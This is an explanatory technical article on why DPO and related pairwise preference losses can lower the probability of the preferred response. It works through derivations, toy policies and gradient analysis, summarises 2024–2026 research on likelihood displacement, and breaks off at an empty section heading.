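# Why pairwise preference training can lower the probability of the preferred response

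## What does a pairwise preference loss ask a model to do?

Pairwise preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a judgment from a person or another model about which response is better. Developers usually apply the method once the model already writes fluent text, to make its responses more helpful or safer. The best-known version is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning.

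Training with DPO and its relatives can reduce the loss while making the better response less probable, which most people do not expect. How this happens depends on which quantity the training changes. Here, the winner is the response in a pair that the data marks as better, and the loser is the other one. Many papers call them "chosen" and "rejected" instead.

### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network condenses the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. A matrix then converts the embedding into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

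$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to one, so a token can gain only what other tokens lose.

The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Suppose a toy vocabulary has three entries: "No", "thanks" and a marker that ends the response. If their logits at the first position are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "No" has probability 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. Suppose also that "thanks" has probability 0.5 after "No", and the end marker has probability 0.9 after "No thanks". The complete response has probability 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.30. Its log-probability, the sum of the three natural logarithms, is about −1.2. Real responses have many more tokens,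 so their probabilities are tiny, and a log-probability of −250 is not unusual. This is one reason researchers work with logarithms.

A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer supplies example responses and training lowers the negative log-probability of each. SFT's target is absolute because the loss on an example falls only if that example's log-probability rises. Preference training normally follows a round of SFT, and sometimes the SFT examples are the preferred responses from the preference data.

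### Scores from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent answer themselves. But a comparison is not a number, and training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, here called the reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

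$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response an even chance. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. (Scores of 101 and 100 predict the same 73% as scores of 1 and 0, a property that matters a good deal later on.)

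To find scores that fit a set of judgments, developers train a reward model. They commonly take the SFT model and add a layer that outputs a single number instead of a distribution over tokens. They then choose its parameters so as to make the observed judgments as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

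with $y_w$ the winner, $y_l$ the loser and the average running over the pairs in the data. This is ordinary binary classification: given two responses, predict which one the judge picked.

### Deriving DPO

A reward model only scores text. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second stage trains the policy to produce text with a high score. The policy must not wander too far, though, because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted on, and because a policy that chases the score without restraint can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. So the objective contains a penalty for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the one the training starts from:

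$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

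RLHF optimizes this objective by trial and error. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the parameters. This process takes a lot of computing resources and is often unstable. Wolfe's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* notes that PPO keeps four models in memory, while DPO needs two. DPO can avoid the trial and error because the objective has an exact solution on paper.

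Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms merge into one logarithm, with $\pi$ above the line and $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ below it. The quantity below the line does not add up to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum makes it one:

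$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The remaining objective is to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward, then divided by the partition function $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one.

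For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and that $\beta$ is 1. The reweighted values are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, so $Z$ is about 2.15 and the optimal probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

For a real model nobody can carry out that sum, because it runs over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got round the obstacle by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

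$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the small case, $\log Z$ is 0.77. Adding it to A's log-ratio of −0.77 gives A's reward of 0, and adding it to B's log-ratio of 0.23 gives B's reward of 1. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Because both responses answer the same prompt, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both rewards and cancels. Subtracting A's log-ratio from B's gives $0.23 - (-0.77) = 1$, which is the correct difference, so we don't need to know $Z$.

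The last step is to put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, write the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown optimum, and fit it to the judgments in the way one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The implicit reward of a response is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is the formula for the reward without its $Z$ term. It is positive if the response has become more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if it has become less probable. The margin $m$ is the winner's log-probability minus the loser's, each taken relative to the reference policy, and the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. When training starts from the reference policy, the implicit rewards and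 the margin are all zero, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows, but it doesn't reach zero at any finite margin.

The derivation is exact, but it guarantees only the endpoint of training, and only if the policy can represent any distribution over responses and the data cover every response. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) observes that preference methods all aim at the same optimal policy, but that reaching it would take full data coverage and infinite computation. A real training run has a finite set of pairs and stops before it reaches that policy.

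Other losses in the family apply a different function to the same margin. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, $(m - 1/(2\tau))^2$, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) classes it as a regression loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports that IPO's inventors worried that DPO regularises too weakly and can drive a policy towards deterministic answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) write DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) as a convex function of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, with the reference policy absorbed into the function. For SLiC, this function is smooth except at a kink.

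### The gradient and its obvious reading

Training lowers the loss by small steps against its gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

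The logistic factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1, and it equals one half when the margin is zero. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, a pair with a margin of $30$ has a weight of about 0.05, and a pair with a margin of $-30$ has a weight of about 0.95. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight, the model could degenerate. But the weight depends only on the margin, and it multiplies the winner's and loser's terms by the same amount.

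Inside the bracket, the winner's gradient has a plus sign and the loser's has a minus sign. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) described the first term as raising the winner's probability and the second as lowering the loser's, and Wolfe explains the gradient in the same words. Each description is right for its term taken alone, since a small enough step along the winner's gradient does raise the winner's probability. Training, however, takes one step along the combined direction, through parameters that both responses share, and the loss changes only with the difference between their log-probabilities. The loss can therefore improve while the winner becomes less probable. If both log-probabilities start at −100, and the winner's drops to −110 while the loser's drops to −150, the margin grows by 40 and the loss improves.

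### What the reports of 2024 found

Several groups published separate curves for winners and losers in the first half of 2024, and the obvious reading did not survive them. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, on the grade-school arithmetic problems of the GSM8K dataset. They sampled 30 solutions per problem and paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that did not, which yielded some 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Under standard DPO the margin kept growing throughout while the log-probability of the correct solutions fell. It fell more clearly when the model had first gone through SFT on those same solutions. (An added term for the winner's own log-probability reversed the fall.)

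While the curves fell, the model's accuracy on arithmetic test problems rose from 55.6% before training to 61.8% after DPO. Plain SFT on the dataset's own worked solutions did slightly better, at 63.5%. The preferred response can evidently become less likely even as the model improves, which is part of why the effect is easy to miss if one watches only the loss and the test score.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) called the obvious reading a "surface level interpretation" in *From r to Q*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. With SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of winners and losers both fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the winners' implicit reward stayed above zero. Running SFT first therefore changed the direction in which the winners moved, which fits the sharper fall that Pang and colleagues saw after SFT. The result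 is relevant to standard practice because the original DPO paper (2023) recommends SFT on the winners when the model that produced the pairs is not available as a reference.

Tajwar and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of both responses on held-out data, so their results are not limited to the training pairs. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with simulated preferences, both log-probabilities fell. With the larger Mistral-7B model and a different dataset, UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as one would first expect. They attribute this to UltraFeedback pairing responses from models of unequal ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so that the two responses differ more in content. The comparison shows that the fall is common but not inevitable. Their explanation is plausible,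 but the two runs also differ in model size and starting point, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

In the same experiments, when Tajwar and colleagues fine-tuned only on the preferred responses, the rejected responses also became more probable. Pang and colleagues saw the same on GSM8K. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses tend to rise or fall together, whichever response the training targets.

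Razin and colleagues named this phenomenon likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the winners over the training data are lower than at the start of preference training. The same test applies to a single pair. Their definition has no separate condition on the loser, although in the reported cases the loser's log-probability usually falls too, and by more. The average can fall even if some winners' log-probabilities rise.

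*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports large drops in the log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses. GPT-2 Medium, an old and small model, was trained with DPO on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless dialogue. The preferred responses' average log-probability fell from −247.2 at epoch 1 (an epoch is one pass over the data) to −280.5 by epoch 100 and −308.3 by epoch 1000. Over the same period, the rejected responses' average fell from −258.9 to −334.5 and then to −436.9.

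Over the whole run, the winners' log-probability fell by 61, making a typical winner more than $10^{26}$ times less probable. The losers' fell by 178, so the difference grew elevenfold, from 11.7 to 128.6, and the loss went down. A thousand passes over a hundred pairs is far more training than a practical run uses, and the exact size of the drop should not be generalized to other settings. But more than half of the drop had happened by epoch 100, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also shows both log-probabilities falling after SFT in Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogue preferences.

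The preferred response's probability can also change direction within a single run. In a small simulation in *3D-Properties* (2024), the probability of preferred responses rose early in DPO and fell later, while that of rejected responses fell from the start. Two researchers who stop the same training at different points could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether DPO raises or lowers the preferred response's probability.

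## Why does the loss leave absolute probabilities open?

A pairwise loss depends on one number per pair, the margin, but a policy gives each of the two responses its own probability. Adding a constant $c$ to both log-probabilities leaves the margin where it was:

$$(\log \pi_w + c) - (\log \pi_l + c) = \log \pi_w - \log \pi_l$$

Adding the same constant $c$ to both responses' log-probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because the difference between them stays the same and the reference policy's log-probabilities are fixed. With $c = -50$, both responses become about $10^{22}$ times less probable at the same loss. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the same problem "under-specification"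 across the whole family of margin losses. IPO and SLiC have exactly the same problem as DPO. Some later losses divide each log-probability by the length of its response. To leave these losses unchanged, the shift in each log-probability must be proportional to its response's length, but a single difference still can't determine both log-probabilities.

### Three policies with the same loss

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy gives the winner a probability of 0.40, the loser 0.40 and all other responses together 0.20. The policies P, Q and R below differ greatly.

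| Policy | Winner | Loser | All else | Winner's implicit reward | Loser's implicit reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| P | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 1.10 | 0.288 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.29 | −1.39 | 1.10 | 0.288 |
| R | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | −2.59 | −3.69 | 1.10 | 0.288 |

In P, Q and R the winner is three times as probable as the loser, so the margin is $\log 3$. The logistic function maps this to 0.75, and the loss is $-\log 0.75 = 0.288$. Subtracting $\log 2$ from both log-probabilities in P gives Q, and subtracting $\log 10$ from both in Q gives R. A user would see the winner 60% of the time under P but only 3% of the time under R, where 96% of the outputs would be text that no judge compared with anything. The weight in the DPO gradient is 0.25 for all three, so it does not increase to move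 a policy that has drifted to R back towards the winner.

At odds of 3 to 1, the winner's probability can be at most 0.75, because the loser's must be a third as large and the two cannot sum to more than one. It can take any positive value up to that limit. The loss can also fall while both responses become more probable. For example, a policy that assigns 0.55 to the winner, 0.42 to the loser and 0.03 to the rest has a loss of 0.567, which is lower than the reference policy's.

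Yuan and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses on held-out pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. Both tended to rise in one run, especially near the end, and both fell in another, while the margin grew in each. They point out that the joint rise matters most in safety training, which aims to make harmful responses rarer, because a growing margin does not guarantee that. Which of the permitted policies a run reaches depends on where it starts and on how shared parameters link the two responses.

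### Why a reward model can ignore the constant

DPO's loss comes from reward modelling, where a free constant in the reward is known to be harmless. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that they also lead to the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. Adding 5 to the reward of every response multiplies every reweighted probability by $e^5$, but it also multiplies their sum, the partition function, by $e^5$, so dividing by that sum removes the change. DPO's formula selects the one reward function in each equivalent set whose reweighted probabilities already sum to one.

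That argument covers a constant added to *every* response to a prompt. The pairwise loss leaves something else free, namely a constant added to the two labelled responses and to no others. A reward model can lower two scores and leave all the rest alone. A policy can't, because its probabilities must sum to one, so whatever the labelled responses lose goes to responses absent from the data. Between P and Q the pair gives up 0.40, and "all else" grows from 0.20 to 0.60. (In a real model two exact texts hold almost no probability, so a single pair frees very little. The amount becomes important when the fall spreads to the many texts that resemble them.)

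The three policies imply different rewards for the responses that nobody compared. The implicit reward of "all else" is 0.41 below the winner's in P, 1.39 above it in Q, and 4.16 above it in R. Each policy is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own reward function, and all three reward functions fit the judgment on the pair equally well.

### What became of the KL penalty?

The DPO loss uses the probabilities of only two responses, and computing the KL divergence from the reference policy requires the probabilities of all of them. The loss therefore can't measure this divergence, although it contains $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and is derived from an objective that penalizes leaving the reference policy. That penalty would distinguish the three policies, whose divergences from the reference are 0.10, 0.43 and 1.39.

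In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) restrict the penalty in the original objective to responses that appear in the data, and still derive the same DPO loss. Minimising that loss is therefore equally consistent with an objective that does nothing to keep unseen responses near the reference.

This altered objective can have optima in which every labelled response loses probability. For each response, the KL divergence contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, t \log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of the response's new probability to its reference probability. The function $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. When the sum runs over all responses, the ratios must average 1 under the reference policy, so the divergence is lowest when $t = 1$ everywhere. When the sum runs over only the labelled responses, their ratios don't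 have to average 1, so the penalty is lowest when each response falls to about 37% of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as every labelled response's, then in every optimum each labelled response, including the preferred one, has at most $1/e$ of its reference probability. This condition is easy to meet when each prompt has only two labelled responses.

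In the example, let the winner and "all else" both have reward $\log 3$ and the loser have reward 0. With the full penalty, the optimal policy gives the winner probability 0.55, the loser 0.18 and all else 0.27. With the penalty on the labelled pair only, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. Both policies favour the winner over the loser by 3 to 1, so both have a DPO loss of 0.288. The theorem describes optimal policies but doesn't show that gradient descent moves towards the bad ones.

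### Comparisons that reach every response

More judgments of the same pair would not determine the absolute probabilities. If judges prefer the winner 75% of the time, even unlimited judgments fix only the odds, at 3 to 1 in this example, and P, Q and R all minimise the average loss.

Comparisons with the remaining responses would help. Suppose they fix the odds of the winner against "all else" at 3 to 1 as well. If the winner's probability is $w$, the loser and the rest each have $w/3$, and since the three must sum to one, $w$ is 0.60. Only P is left. In Q the winner-to-rest odds are 1 to 2, and in R they are 1 to 32. (Because the reference policy already favours the winner over the rest by 2 to 1, these odds correspond to judges who prefer the winner 60% of the time.)

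In general, the comparisons determine absolute probabilities only if they link every response to every other, directly or through a chain of other responses. If a group of responses has no link to the rest, their probabilities can all rise or fall by the same factor without changing the loss. A typical prompt in a preference dataset links only two responses and leaves an astronomical number of other possible responses unlinked.

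Guo and colleagues express this as a difference between two losses. The population loss averages over all the pairs that some distribution $\mu$ could supply, with the true preference probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \mu}\big[\,p(y_1 \succ y_2)\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_1) - \hat r_\theta(y_2)\big)\big]$$

If $\mu$ gives every response a positive probability and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, every ratio enters this loss and exactly one policy minimises it. Developers can compute only the sample loss, which replaces $\mu$ and $p$ with the frequencies in a finite dataset.

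In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a similar guarantee for a related loss, the squared error between differences in a known reward and differences in implicit reward. If the pairs cover all responses, the reference policy gives every response some probability, and the rewards are finite, then any policy that minimises this loss also maximises the KL-penalised objective, whatever the value of $\beta$. The problem therefore comes from incomplete coverage rather than from fitting differences. No dataset can cover all responses, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 tokens.

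### When the label is certain

The example assumes that judges sometimes disagree, which keeps the odds finite. Most datasets contain only one judgment per pair, so the observed preference is 100%, and the Bradley–Terry model can fit that only with an infinite difference in reward. The loss approaches zero as the margin grows to infinity, and a policy can achieve this by driving the loser's probability to zero while the winner's probability stays at any positive value.

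The DPO loss can be lower for a policy that hardly ever produces the winner than for one that nearly always does. If a policy gives the winner a probability of 0.01, the loser 0.000001 and all other responses the remainder, the odds of the winner over the loser are 10,000 to 1 and the loss is 0.0001. A policy that gives the winner 0.97 and the loser 0.03 has a higher loss of 0.030.

Fisch and colleagues generalise this to a whole dataset, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that every response has its own adjustable parameter. Then a policy reaches the minimum if and only if the total probability of all the losers goes to zero while every winner keeps a probability above zero. The minimisers include policies that put nearly all their probability on texts outside the dataset. Raising $\beta$ slows the approach to such a policy but does not change the end point. IPO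 has a finite target margin, so it does not push the margin towards infinity, but a policy can have that margin whether the probabilities of the two responses are high or low.

They argue that their assumptions are closer to practice than they seem, because datasets usually have only one or a few annotations per pair and models have billions of parameters. This is fair for the labels, but giving each response its own parameter is a much stronger simplification, because a real network cannot adjust one text without affecting others, and training stops at a finite margin. The result is best read as describing which policies the loss ranks highest, not as predicting where a normal run ends.

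### Splitting the loss into two terms

Guo and colleagues trace the gap to one part of the loss. For a single pair, write $d = \beta m$. Because $\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d) = d$, the DPO loss splits as follows:

$$-\log \sigma(d) = \log 2 - \frac{d}{2} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(d))\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(q)$ is the distribution of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. For P, Q and R the sum is 0.693 − 0.549 + 0.144 = 0.288. The term $-d/2$ lowers the loss at a constant rate as the margin grows. The KL term raises the loss whenever the two implicit rewards differ, whichever response the judge chose.

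Their Theorem 3.1 extends the split to the population loss, which has the same gradient as

$$\underbrace{-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[s(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{optimizer}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2 \sim \mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_1) - \hat r_\theta(y_2)))\big)\Big]}_{\text{regularizer}}$$

The score $s(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a random response from $\mu$, minus one half. It lies between −½ and ½ and averages zero. The optimizer is pointwise, meaning it multiplies each response's log-probability by that response's score. The regularizer contains no preference labels.

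How tightly the regularizer constrains the policy depends on which responses it covers. It is zero only when all of those responses have the same ratio of new to reference probability. If it covers every response, that ratio must be one, because both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the policy must equal the reference. If it covers only the labelled pair, then (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) and (0.04, 0.04, 0.92) both give zero. Ordinary DPO estimates both the optimizer and the regularizer on the labelled pairs. The optimizer term depends on labels, so it is limited to those pairs, but the regularizer could cover every response. Guo and colleagues identify its restriction to labelled pairs as the root cause of underdetermination.

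To test the idea on paper they keep the optimizer on the data and restore the full regularizer, with a coefficient $\alpha$ for its strength. A hat on $\mu$ or $s$ marks a quantity computed from the dataset. Theorem 3.2 states that if $\mu$ gives every response a positive probability and an optimal policy $\pi^*$ exists, with implicit reward $\hat r_*$, then for every response $y$

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_*(y) - \hat r_*(y')\big) - \tfrac12\Big] = \frac{\hat\mu(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\hat s(y)$$

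The left side is the score that the policy implies for $y$, and the right side is the score in the data, weighted by how often $y$ appears there relative to $\mu$. Corollary 3.3 follows because the logistic function always increases. Every response that is missing from the data or has a score of zero has the same ratio $C$ of new to reference probability. Labelled responses with positive scores have ratios above $C$, and those with negative scores have ratios below it. The probabilities of the labelled responses can no longer all rise or fall together, because the unlabelled responses provide a fixed level for comparison.

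In the example, let $\mu$ equal the reference probabilities, $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.5625$. The winner's score in the data is ¼ and the loser's is −¼, because each response counts as tied with itself. The condition then has one solution, a policy of about (0.76, 0.10, 0.14), with $C$ at 0.69. The winner's probability rises here, and it always rises with one labelled pair per prompt, because the winner has the largest ratio and the ratios average one under the reference policy. With several preferred responses to one prompt, the probability of a weakly preferred one can fall when $C$ is below one, by the corollary.

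The claim about the root cause needs qualifying because the optimizer term also leaves the absolute level open on labelled pairs. The scores in the data average zero, so adding a constant to every labelled log-probability doesn't change that term. Unlike the optimizer term, however, the regularizer can be extended to unlabelled responses without collecting more judgments. Guo and colleagues show that, at the strength used above, the restored loss is equivalent to DPO with invented comparisons in which every unlabelled response ties with every labelled one. This closes the gap in the same way as real comparisons would, but it assumes that the unlabelled responses are neither better nor worse than the labelled ones.

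Both conditions of the theorem are hard to meet. Full support requires the regularizer to cover every possible text, which no computer can do, and drawing some extra samples would leave the probabilities of all other texts as unconstrained as before. PRO, the training method that Guo and colleagues build on the theorem, treats all unlabelled responses as one. The second condition, that an optimum exists, depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ in the example, the left side of the condition for the winner stays below 0.30 while the right side is 0.3125, so no policy satisfies it, and the loss falls without limit as the loser's probability goes to zero. Guo and colleagues prove that an optimum exists once $\alpha$ is large enough.

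## What happens to winner and loser in a single training step?

The DPO loss permits policies in which the winner has become less probable, but whether gradient descent reaches one depends on how each training step changes the probabilities of the two responses. In the simplest case, where every response has its own adjustable score and training uses a single pair, the winner's probability cannot fall.

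### One pair with separate logits

Treat each complete response as one option in a softmax, with its own logit $s_i$. A small increase in a response's own logit raises its log-probability at the rate $1 - p_i$. A small increase in another response's logit lowers it at the rate $p_j$:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial s_i} = 1 - p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial s_j} = -p_j$$

The winner and the loser have the same denominator in the softmax, so it cancels from the margin, which depends only on $s_w - s_l$. A DPO step therefore raises $s_w$ by some amount $C$, lowers $s_l$ by the same amount and leaves every other logit alone. $C$ is the step size times $\beta$ times the logistic weight in the gradient, so it is always positive. Adding the two effects gives

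$$\Delta \log p_w \approx C\,(1 - p_w + p_l), \qquad \Delta \log p_l \approx -C\,(1 + p_w - p_l)$$

The winner's probability rises because its own logit rises and the loser's falls. Since $p_w$ is below 1, the winner's bracket is always positive, and by the same reasoning the loser's probability always falls. This holds for a step of any size. The step multiplies the winner's exponential by $e^C$ and no other exponential by more than 1, so the winner's share of the total grows.

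The reference policy in the earlier example gives the winner a probability of 0.40, the loser 0.40 and everything else 0.20. If each response has its own logit and training continues until the winner is three times as probable as the loser, the winner ends near 0.62 and the loser near 0.21. That is close to policy P. Policies Q and R have the same loss, but training this model from that starting point never produces them. Training can lower the winner's probability only if the responses are linked, and in a language model the shared parameters link them.

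Yuan and colleagues prove a version of the control case for real language models with one-token responses. They train only the final matrix, which turns the hidden embedding $h$ into logits, and freeze the rest of the network. They also assume that the model spreads its prediction evenly over $M$ tokens. The winner's probability then rises and the loser's falls. The even spread only simplifies the algebra, because for any prediction the winner's change is the control formula multiplied by $\|h\|^2$. Freezing the embedding matters much more. When Razin and colleagues trained whole language models with DPO, using one prompt and single-token answers, the winner's probability fell in every run.

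*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that in real models the gradients of different responses' logits have similar lengths and are almost orthogonal, so adjusting one logit hardly moves another. It makes this assumption mainly for simplicity, and argues that the correlations become negligible in large enough models. Under this assumption, the control formula holds, up to a constant factor, and a step on a single pair can't lower the winner's probability. The assumption is hard to reconcile with the correlations that other groups have measured in training.

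### One pair with shared parameters

Let $a$ be the gradient of the winner's log-probability and $b$ the gradient of the loser's. Their inner product $\langle a, b \rangle$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when a small step along one response's gradient also raises the other's log-probability. The inner product of $a$ with itself is its squared norm, $\|a\|^2$, which measures how steep the gradient is.

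A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by $C(a - b)$. For a small step, the change in any log-probability is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\,\big(\|a\|^2 - \langle a, b \rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\,\big(\langle a, b \rangle - \|b\|^2\big)$$

Each response's change in probability depends partly on the other's gradient, a dependence Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or negative, the winner's probability rises and the loser's falls, as most people expect. A positive inner product works against both changes and can reverse one of them.

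Suppose a model has two parameters, the winner's gradient is $a = (1,1)$, and the loser's is $b = (2,1)$. The inner product is $1 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 3$, and the squared norms are 2 and 5. With $C = 1$, the winner's log-probability changes by $2 - 3 = -1$ and the loser's by $3 - 5 = -2$, so the margin grows by 1. Both fall because the step, $a - b = (-1, 0)$, lowers only the first parameter, which reduces the loser's log-probability twice as much as the winner's.

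| Winner's gradient | Loser's gradient | Inner product | Squared norms | Winner's change | Loser's change | Margin's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 and 5 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 and 5 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 5 and 2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

Apart from borderline ties, a single step has only three possible outcomes. If the inner product is smaller than both squared norms, the winner rises and the loser falls. If it lies between them, the outcome depends on which norm is larger. Both fall if the loser's norm is larger, with the loser falling more, and both rise if the winner's norm is larger, with the winner rising more.

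A step on one pair cannot lower the winner and raise the loser, at least to first order. That would need an inner product larger than $\|a\|^2$ and also larger than $\|b\|^2$, and therefore larger than their average. But the squared length of $a - b$ cannot be negative:

$$\|a - b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\langle a, b \rangle \ge 0$$

The squared norm of the difference between the two gradients is nonnegative, so their inner product is at most the average of their squared norms. The first-order change in the margin is $C$ times the squared norm of that difference, so a small enough step on a pair never shrinks that pair's margin.

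Real training averages the loss over a batch of pairs, and the guarantee no longer holds for each pair. The probability of pair $i$'s winner changes in proportion to the sum of $C_j \langle a_i, a_j - b_j \rangle$ over every pair $j$ in the batch. Another pair can lower this winner's probability, or raise its loser's, while the average loss improves. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's step. Without momentum, the same three patterns are possible, but the inner products weight each parameter's contribution by its rescaling, so a pair may move from one pattern to another.

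### The length of the gradients

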